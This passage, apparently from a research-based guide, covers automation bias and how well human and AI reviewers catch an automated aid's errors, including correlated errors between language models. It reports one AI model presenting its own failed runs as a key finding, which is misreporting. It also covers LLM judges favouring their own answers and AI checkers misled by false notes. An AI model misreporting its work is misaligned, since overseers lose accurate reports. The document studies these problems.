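Systems that recommend a specific action are riskier than those that only organise information. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The losses grew especially when a system moved from helping people interpret a situation to choosing an action for them.

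Experience gives some protection against over-reliance. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the beginners, and pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement depended less on the AI. However, confidence while using the AI was associated with greater dependence on it. An assessor should record confidence before people see the advice, because afterwards it may partly reflect the advice.

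### When not checking is reasonable

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show a fault in the operators. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should check the system. A system that rarely fails needs few checks, especially if other tasks need attention. Even an operator who checks as often as the risks justify will miss some failures.

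A gauge in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Suppose that, given the operator's other tasks, the best policy is to glance briefly at such a gauge every 30 seconds. An operator who follows this policy will catch only a third of the faults. A detection rate of 33 percent could therefore reflect either complacency or ideal monitoring, and researchers can't tell which without measuring where people look.

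The variable-automation group in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment provides a partial answer. Those volunteers had the same other tasks and caught 82 percent of the failures, so catching far more than a third was possible. Whether it was worth the effort depends on how much the steering and fuel tasks mattered, which volunteers in a laboratory could only guess.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey responded more directly in 2008. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers compared the readings each participant opened before accepting a diagnosis with those needed to verify it. Participants often opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked especially little. This method meets half of Moray and Inagaki's demand because it measures checking separately from errors, but it still depends on the assumption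 that full verification was worth the time.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel attacked the concept of complacency in 2004. When an operator misses something, investigators say he was complacent, and the evidence they give is what he missed. Used this way, the term only renames the error. It also tends to put the blame on the operator, which was Lützhöft and Dekker's objection to the official account of the Royal Majesty grounding.

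Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that trust and related concepts can be measured and are useful for predicting performance. Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different uses of the words. Citing "complacency" as a cause in an accident report often explains nothing. But if researchers change the automation's reliability in an experiment and more people miss failures, that result is equally important whatever it is called.

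### Evidence from real work

Most of the experiments used students or artificial tasks, and professionals may do better with systems they know well. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation helps with routine work but hurts performance when the automation fails. They questioned whether designers should rely on laboratory results for complex workplaces.

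Wickens and colleagues, who had helped to establish the lumberjack effect, replied that this was not a proper test of it. Their reply is partly convincing, because operators lose little when automation fails if it had done little to change their routine work. But realistic simulations are expensive and involve few crews, so they can easily miss a real effect, while the laboratory studies can easily exaggerate one. A manufacturer that wants to know whether the effect occurs in its own control room will therefore have to test for it there.

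Some clinicians rely on AI too little. The nurse pilot study contrasts its results with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists followed correct AI advice more than incorrect advice but mostly kept to their own judgement. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, while the nurses were judging short written cases.

The strongest counterexample comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a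 supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

The fault introduced errors into live work, which no tester could ethically have done deliberately. Staff overrode the software more often on the calls where it was wrong, so general distrust does not fully explain their overrides. They did not catch every wrong score, and an observational study can't show exactly what alerted them. But they had the caller's account of what had happened to the child and could check earlier records, so they could form their own view of the risk.

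The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had no such information about their patients. An assessor who plants errors in the advice should therefore give users the same records, instruments and time that they have at work. Users will seem more credulous than they are if they lack these, and more careful than they are if they get extra time.

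## Calculating what a human or machine check adds

A test with planted errors shows how often a reviewer catches an automated aid's mistakes and how often the reviewer rejects a correct output. An assessor can then combine these rates with the aid's own error rate to calculate whether adding the reviewer leaves fewer errors than using the aid alone or, as sometimes happens, more.

### A worked example

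Suppose an aid handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks every output and has the final say. One reviewer catches 97 percent of the aid's errors and another catches 33 percent. Each also wrongly overturns 1 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs. Assume that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer.

| | No reviewer | Catches 97 percent | Catches 33 percent |
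|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors that get through | 200 | 6 | 134 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Total errors | 200 | 104 | 232 |

Using the second reviewer leaves more errors than using no reviewer. Both reviewers wrongly overturn 1 in every 100 correct outputs, which adds many errors because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. At that rate, a reviewer has to catch 49 percent of the aid's errors to offset the ones it adds. A more accurate aid is harder to improve on. If the aid were wrong in only 100 of 10,000 cases, the reviewer would have to catch 99 of those errors.

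The catch rates come from a laboratory flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which volunteers monitored automation first as their only task and then alongside other work. The 1 percent is invented. None of these figures is an estimate for pharmacists or radiologists, and an assessor should replace them with rates measured on the real work.

Adding up errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the outputs are warfarin doses, and missing a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as wrongly changing a good one. If a wrong change counts as one unit of harm, the aid alone causes 2,000 units, the weaker reviewer reduces this to 1,438, and the stronger one to 158. The weaker reviewer is now worth having. Ignoring the time spent, this holds whenever a missed error does more than about 1.5 times the harm of a wrong overturn. But if the aid's errors are mostly trivial, and a wrong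 overturn delays urgent treatment and does three times the harm of a missed error, even the stronger reviewer increases the total harm, from 200 units to 300.

Review also takes time, about 167 hours for 10,000 cases at a minute each. The stronger reviewer spends about 52 minutes for each error caught, and the weaker one two and a half hours.

### The formula for shared failures

Most of the difference between these reviewers does not show up in their overall accuracy. The stronger one is right in 99.0 percent of cases and the weaker one in 97.7 percent, almost the same as the aid's 98 percent. If the weaker reviewer's 232 errors were independent of the aid's, only about five would fall on the 200 cases the aid got wrong, but in the example 134 do.

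The general formula is

P(both fail) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates of the aid and the reviewer. The product is the chance that both fail if their failures are unrelated. The covariance is the difference between that and the real figure, and is positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases. For the weaker reviewer, the product is 0.02 × 0.0232, or about 0.0005, and the real figure is 0.0134. The covariance is therefore about 0.0129, which means 129 extra shared failures in 10,000 cases. For the stronger reviewer it means about four.

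Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the covariance as

*ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of failures. It is about 0.03 for the stronger reviewer and 0.61 for the weaker one. They also point out how much accuracy figures leave open. Two checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent will both fail in 0.5 percent of cases if their errors are unrelated, but in as many as 5 percent if the better one errs only where the other does.

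Hard cases make the covariance between the aid's failures and the reviewer's positive, even when neither influences the other. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and the aid and the reviewer each fail on 11 percent of the hard cases and 1 percent of the easy ones. Each then fails on 2 percent overall, and multiplying the two rates gives an expected four shared failures in 10,000 cases. But they will both fail on about 12 of the 1,000 hard cases and one of the 9,000 easy ones, or about 13 in all.

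Shared data has the same effect. If a patient's record omits an antibiotic that another clinic prescribed, the warfarin aid and a pharmacist reading the same record will both treat the usual dose as safe. The hourly plot on the Royal Majesty failed this way because the officers took its coordinates from the same receiver that fed the autopilot.

A reviewer who sees the aid's answer first may also adopt it, and in those cases the reviewer is wrong whenever the aid is. A reviewer who copied the aid's answer in two-thirds of cases and made no mistakes in the rest would let through about 133 errors, almost as many as the weaker reviewer in the example.

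### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that if separate people wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, several versions run together and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, and do so independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million. Some advocates concluded that each version therefore didn't need to be as reliable, and one suggestion was to buy software by mail order from hobbyists.

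In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

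Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, when their individual failure rates predict about 126 such tests if failures are unrelated. On two tests, eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed on 71 tests, and one of the California programs, which failed on only 427 tests in total, failed on all 71 of them.

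About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics and rule out the specification as the cause. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

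Most of the programmers were students with little experience outside their courses, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. They concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but that nobody should calculate how much more by multiplying failure rates.

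For the most critical systems, testing cannot justify multiplying the versions' failure rates. By the rule of three, showing that the versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion tests without a shared failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to substitute for experiments.

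### Double-checking medicines

For decades, children's hospitals around the world have required a second nurse to check many drugs before a child receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at one such hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

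Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these, or 1 percent, independently. Another 92.5 percent got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be. The remaining 6.5 percent got an incomplete check or none.

The required checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the true effect could be a useful reduction in errors or a modest increase. The estimate is imprecise partly because so few doses went without a check. 36 doses are also far too few to show what independent checks would achieve.

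Where the check was optional, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 0.71 times the odds on the rest (0.54 to 0.95). Checks may be more careful when a nurse asks for one because something looks odd than when policy requires one. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors. An observational study can't separate these explanations, so the benefit is uncertain. The checks also take a lot of nursing time, at an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses checked.

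*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 relevant studies, ten of them observational, and too little evidence to say that a check by two nurses prevents more errors than a check by one.

Priming has ordinary causes. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, nurses lacked the staff and time for independent checks and saw many of them as superfluous. One said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". But somebody has to prepare the drug again each time, though the prescription may still be right. Even in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

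### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. A team can also use a second model to check the first one's answers, but the check adds little if both models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did accurate models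 from different companies.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since when the key is wrong, two good models will give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. Comparing the models' answers would still be a useful check, because in the other 40 percent of shared failures they gave different wrong answers, which would reveal a problem.

Newer results also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, by Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluation, describes a benchmark of office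 tasks. When models from two laboratories failed the same task, they had at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations in forecasting, of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures need more caution, because two sensible forecasters will both be far off when something unlikely happens, so part of any such correlation comes from the events and not from a shared mistake.

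Choosing a checker from a different company is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open-weight models, judge the same statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as their text. With one way of reading that activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. About half of these shared errors would be expected even if the two models' errors were independent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so a team should measure the pair it plans to use.

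This also explains why a more accurate checker can be the better choice even though accurate models make more similar errors. A larger share of its errors may match the first model's, but it makes fewer errors overall.

Adding more AI judges has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much independent information as two votes. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors all have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.44 would make nine judges equivalent to about two. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones.

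### AI systems as checkers

A model that checks another system's output usually sees that output first, like the second nurse in a primed check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured the effect on models that look for security flaws in program code. Many teams give such a model notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of functions, each a flawed function and its repaired version, and varied only the notes. Some notes were true. Others falsely described a missing safety check as present, or a check in the repaired version as missing.

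False assurances lowered the model's detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because they led the model to search for the supposedly missing check and find it, while assurances prompted no such search. The false assurances raised the covariance in the formula because the model now failed on the cases where the tool had failed.

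Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code first, in a separate request, recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and about half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been chance. The experiment used invented notes and isolated functions in two programming languages, so the size of the effect in a real project could be quite different. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, so a team's model may not need the analyser's assurances at all.

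A model that grades work against its own answers will pass the mistakes it shares. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. It understated the stronger models' accuracy because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

The problem should be worst when a model judges its own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff regularly do, and its October 2026 round produced a mistake that a model reviewing itself could easily let through. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

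Some models also favour their own answers, but others do not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, while nine marked it down and three did neither. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a team can't know a particular model's bias without testing it.

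### When a correlated check is still worth having

A check is worth having when

*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *t*

where *p* is the aid's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the checker catches, and *L* is the harm each of those errors would have done. On the other side, *f* is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly overturns, *M* is the harm of each wrong overturn, and *t* is the cost of checking one case. Shared failures lower *c*, but they don't have to lower it to the point where the check is useless.

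In Knight and Leveson's data, a program picked at random from the 27 failed on about 700 of the million tests, and a random pair failed together on about 13. That is roughly 36 times as many joint failures as expected if the programs failed independently, but still 54 times fewer failures than a single program had. One poor program caused half of all the failures. Without it, a pair would still fail together at least 25 times less often than a single program would fail.

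Correlated checks are most useful where a false alarm does little harm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. This can delay a train needlessly, but it helps prevent a wrong green light, which could cause a collision. The Airbus A310 used two programs in the same way to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely with backup procedures.

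Where no such safe state exists, a third person can settle the disagreements. In the worked example, the weaker reviewer disagrees with the aid in 164 cases, and the aid is wrong in 66 of them. If a specialist examines those 164 cases and always decides correctly, 134 errors remain instead of 232. This reviewer alone left more errors than having no reviewer, but together with the specialist removes a third of the aid's errors. The specialist sees fewer than 2 percent of the cases.

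The benefit of a correlated check disappears if people treat it as independent and cut other safeguards because of it. A hospital that assumes six errors are getting through, when the number is 134, may stop the follow-up tests that would have caught the others.

An assessor estimating *c* should use the aid's own past errors wherever possible. A planted error, such as a randomly altered dose, tests whether the reviewer is paying attention, but it will usually fall on an easy case with a complete record, where it is easy to notice. A real error may come from a difficult case or missing data that would mislead the reviewer too. At an error rate of 2 percent, collecting 100 real errors takes about 5,000 cases with known answers. The assessor can mix these errors with correct outputs, give them all to the proposed checker under normal working conditions, and count how many errors it catches.

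## Designing checks that stay independent

A reviewer can make the same errors as an automated aid by copying its answer, working from the same faulty data, or no longer checking because the aid is usually right. Designers have remedies for all three problems, but each takes time or money, and most can stop working without anyone noticing.

### Judging first

One way to prevent copying is to hide the aid's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. A pharmacist using the warfarin aid would enter a dose before seeing the recommended one. If the two doses differed, the patient would need a second look.

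Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions that were correct for 75 percent of the meals and missed the main source of carbohydrates in the rest. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

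| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42 percent | 56 percent | 57 percent |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 percent | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64 percent | 48 percent |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall, the forcing designs brought no clear gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the overall share of right choices by about five points. It rose by only one, which implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

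The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca said in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that participants disliked the forcing designs, but their ratings are less clear. On a five-point scale for whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy hard thinking disliked these designs the most but also gained the most from them. A hospital can require its staff to use such a design, but people using consumer software may switch to something easier.

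### Does the order matter for doctors?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people who judged each picture before seeing the AI's answer with people who saw the answer first and then reconsidered with it hidden. The participants were 623 laypeople, who were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who were asked to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases.

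The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a point for laypeople and two points for physicians, and either could be chance. But the order did seem to affect how many people were "deferential", which the researchers defined as being right only on pictures the AI got right. Among physicians who received explanations written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI went first. Orson Xu, the lead author, calls this a form of automation bias in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which accompanied the study's publication in Nature Medicine in August 2026.

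The measure of deference is crude. Each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions, and without the AI their first diagnosis was right in 11.5 percent of cases. If the pictures with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have about a three in four chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. Physicians' low accuracy without the AI also weakens the study's finding that they resisted wrong advice, because wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

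*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear advantage in having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Seventy doctors worked through written cases and scored 85 percent when the AI's opinion came first, 82 percent when it came second, and 75 percent with ordinary references only. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the AI scored about 87 percent alone and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so doctors who judged first had few AI mistakes to catch. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions.

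The trial also showed that the AI can copy the doctor. In the second-opinion group, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers, compared with 3 percent when the AI had answered first. The software should therefore send the AI only the case and compare the two answers afterwards.

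Having people make their own judgement before they see the aid's recommendation stops working when that judgement becomes a formality. A pharmacist in a hurry might enter the patient's current dose every time and then accept whatever the aid recommends. The service can detect this by logging the first answers and how long they took, and by checking whether their accuracy is falling.

### Showing how confident the system is

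A reviewer who knows only that an aid is right 90 percent of the time can't tell which answers to doubt. If the aid also gives a confidence figure for each case, the reviewer can spend more time on the cases where confidence is low.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail need nearly opposite responses, so following a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

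A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, applied the idea to language models. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who had led the earlier ChatGPT trial, and his colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

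The rating the physicians received was the average of ratings from three other language models, each from a different family, rather than ChatGPT's own confidence. This helps because a model that is confidently wrong would give itself a high rating.

But the method depends on the other models not making the same error. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three other models had no particular reason to make them too. They are more likely to share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, since different models often choose the same wrong answer. When they do, the light could be green, and the physician might then check less than with no light at all. The gain in ordinary use could therefore be smaller than 7.6 points.

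The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together. Separating their effects would take four groups: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Until someone runs that trial, McGuirl and Sarter's result suggests that the case-by-case signal contributes more to the benefit, because their comparison group already knew the overall reliability. A hospital that showed only the model's average accuracy would have little reason to expect the same benefit.

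Running the display mainly requires three extra model answers for each case. Someone also has to keep testing whether the ratings are right. If the display gives each of 200 recommendations a 90 percent chance of being correct, about 20 should turn out wrong. If 40 are wrong, the ratings are too high and encourage people to trust bad advice, so the hospital should turn the display off until someone has corrected it.

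### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error by exposing a false fact or a bad step, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

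| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct | 75 percent | 65 percent | 80 percent |
| Radiologists' gain over having no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1 percent | 87.7 percent | 90.8 percent |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2 percent | 75.0 percent | 94.0 percent |
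| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6 percent | 80.0 percent | 30.4 percent |

Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning produced it by helping radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The last row gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They also followed 94 percent of the correct diagnoses whose step-by-step explanations were wrong. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, its errors should have made them hesitate more.

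Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. But that comparison leaves out many cases where the format could have mattered, and the step-by-step format still did better in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. The experiment therefore supports asking a model for its reasoning, but not counting that reasoning as a check.

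The list of five diagnoses was the least effective format for protecting radiologists from errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. The formats also had errors in different cases, which may explain some of the difference.

Explanations more clearly persuaded the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study. A language model's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only a prediction and a confidence figure, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. At those rates, the written explanation gives better average results whenever the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time, but it makes people more vulnerable to the AI's errors. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the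 physicians improved most with the prediction alone, though the differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance.

Trust is a bad guide to whether an explanation works. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that adding explanations to an AI made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. Both effects would be harmful in a case the AI got wrong.

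Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps people decide well only if it lets them verify the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports results that fit this claim. Its participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Over-reliance on wrong suggestions was highest with no explanation, lower with partial explanations and lowest with full ones. In tasks like these, a person can check the answer by adding up the lengths of a path or looking up a word, but a layperson who reads that a mole has an "irregular border" has no similar way to check.

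A warfarin aid's explanation such as "INR 3.8, target 2 to 3, no new medicines recorded, dose cut by 10 percent" gives the pharmacist three facts to check and a reason to ask the patient about new medicines, whereas "this dose suits the patient's profile" gives them nothing to verify. Reading the detailed explanation might take 20 seconds and checking it a minute or two. The service can test whether pharmacists use the explanations by occasionally attaching one from a different patient in a training session. If nobody notices, the explanations are making the recommendations look better without helping pharmacists check them.

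### Accountability and practice with failures

People check more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions in a simulated flight task. These students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not held accountable.

The result may not apply to professionals. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. If so, accountability would help most where responsibility is vague, such as when an office worker approves an AI's output and assumes someone else has checked it.

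Reviewers' independence also depends on what they are accountable for. A pharmacist who has to explain a long queue, but never a wrong dose, has a reason to approve faster. If managers question only decisions to overrule the aid, staff will learn to agree with it. A fairer method is to pick a few decisions at random each week, including accepted recommendations, and ask what evidence the reviewer looked at. Ten five-minute conversations would take less than an hour. If the answers start to repeat the aid's wording, the reviewers have probably stopped looking for their own evidence.

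People seem to check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have seen it fail in training than if they have only been warned that it can. In a 2008 experiment with the simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 participants in two groups. One group encountered some wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice, while the other was only told that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, though not all of them. The experiment was too small to establish how many wrong decisions this practice would prevent.

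This fits the earlier results. Neither lessons on automation bias nor a second crew member reduced omission errors, and even physicians trained to evaluate AI output scored lower when given flawed advice. A second person who sees the same screen and has also never seen the aid fail has much the same reasons to trust it.

A service could use the aid's real mistakes to train pharmacists to catch its errors. New pharmacists might spend two hours reviewing 40 past cases without being told which five the aid got wrong. The cases should include missing warnings as well as wrong doses, so that trainees practise noticing both. The effect may fade as pharmacists keep seeing the aid get cases right. The service could judge when to repeat the session by logging which parts of the record pharmacists open before accepting a dose.

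### Planted errors

Airports use a continuous version of this practice. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. The screener knows that a threat could appear at any time, and the airport gets a running measure of how many of the inserted images screeners catch.

This might help because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported that they had slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

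The same result shows that a few planted errors may measure alertness without improving it. The researchers added the cancers slowly enough to keep the overall rate almost unchanged, and the radiologists kept missing them. A service has to plant many more errors to make them feel common, and reviewers who expect more errors will usually raise more false alarms too. The high-rate session was also a test with no real patients waiting, which may account for part of the improvement.

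Suppose a pharmacist reviews 50 recommendations a day and the aid is wrong once in 1,000. The pharmacist will see a real error about once every 20 working days. Planting one error a day would make errors about 20 times as common, while adding one case to every 50 the pharmacist reviews, and would give about 20 results a month. If the pharmacist caught 12 of the 20, the true catch rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent, so the pharmacy could use a month's results to detect a collapse in checking but not a small decline.

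The software has to withdraw every planted error before it can do harm, whether or not the reviewer catches it. For example, a planted wrong dose should appear on the review screen but never enter the patient's prescription. Managers should use the results to improve the process rather than to rank staff, because ranking gives reviewers a reason to warn each other about planted errors.

Planted errors stop being useful when reviewers learn to recognise them. If altered doses always ended in an odd number, for instance, reviewers would soon learn to look for odd numbers. The service can check for this by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors that come to light later. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the planted errors but 40 percent of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy and the 90 percent overstates how well reviewers catch real errors.

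### Checking against a different source

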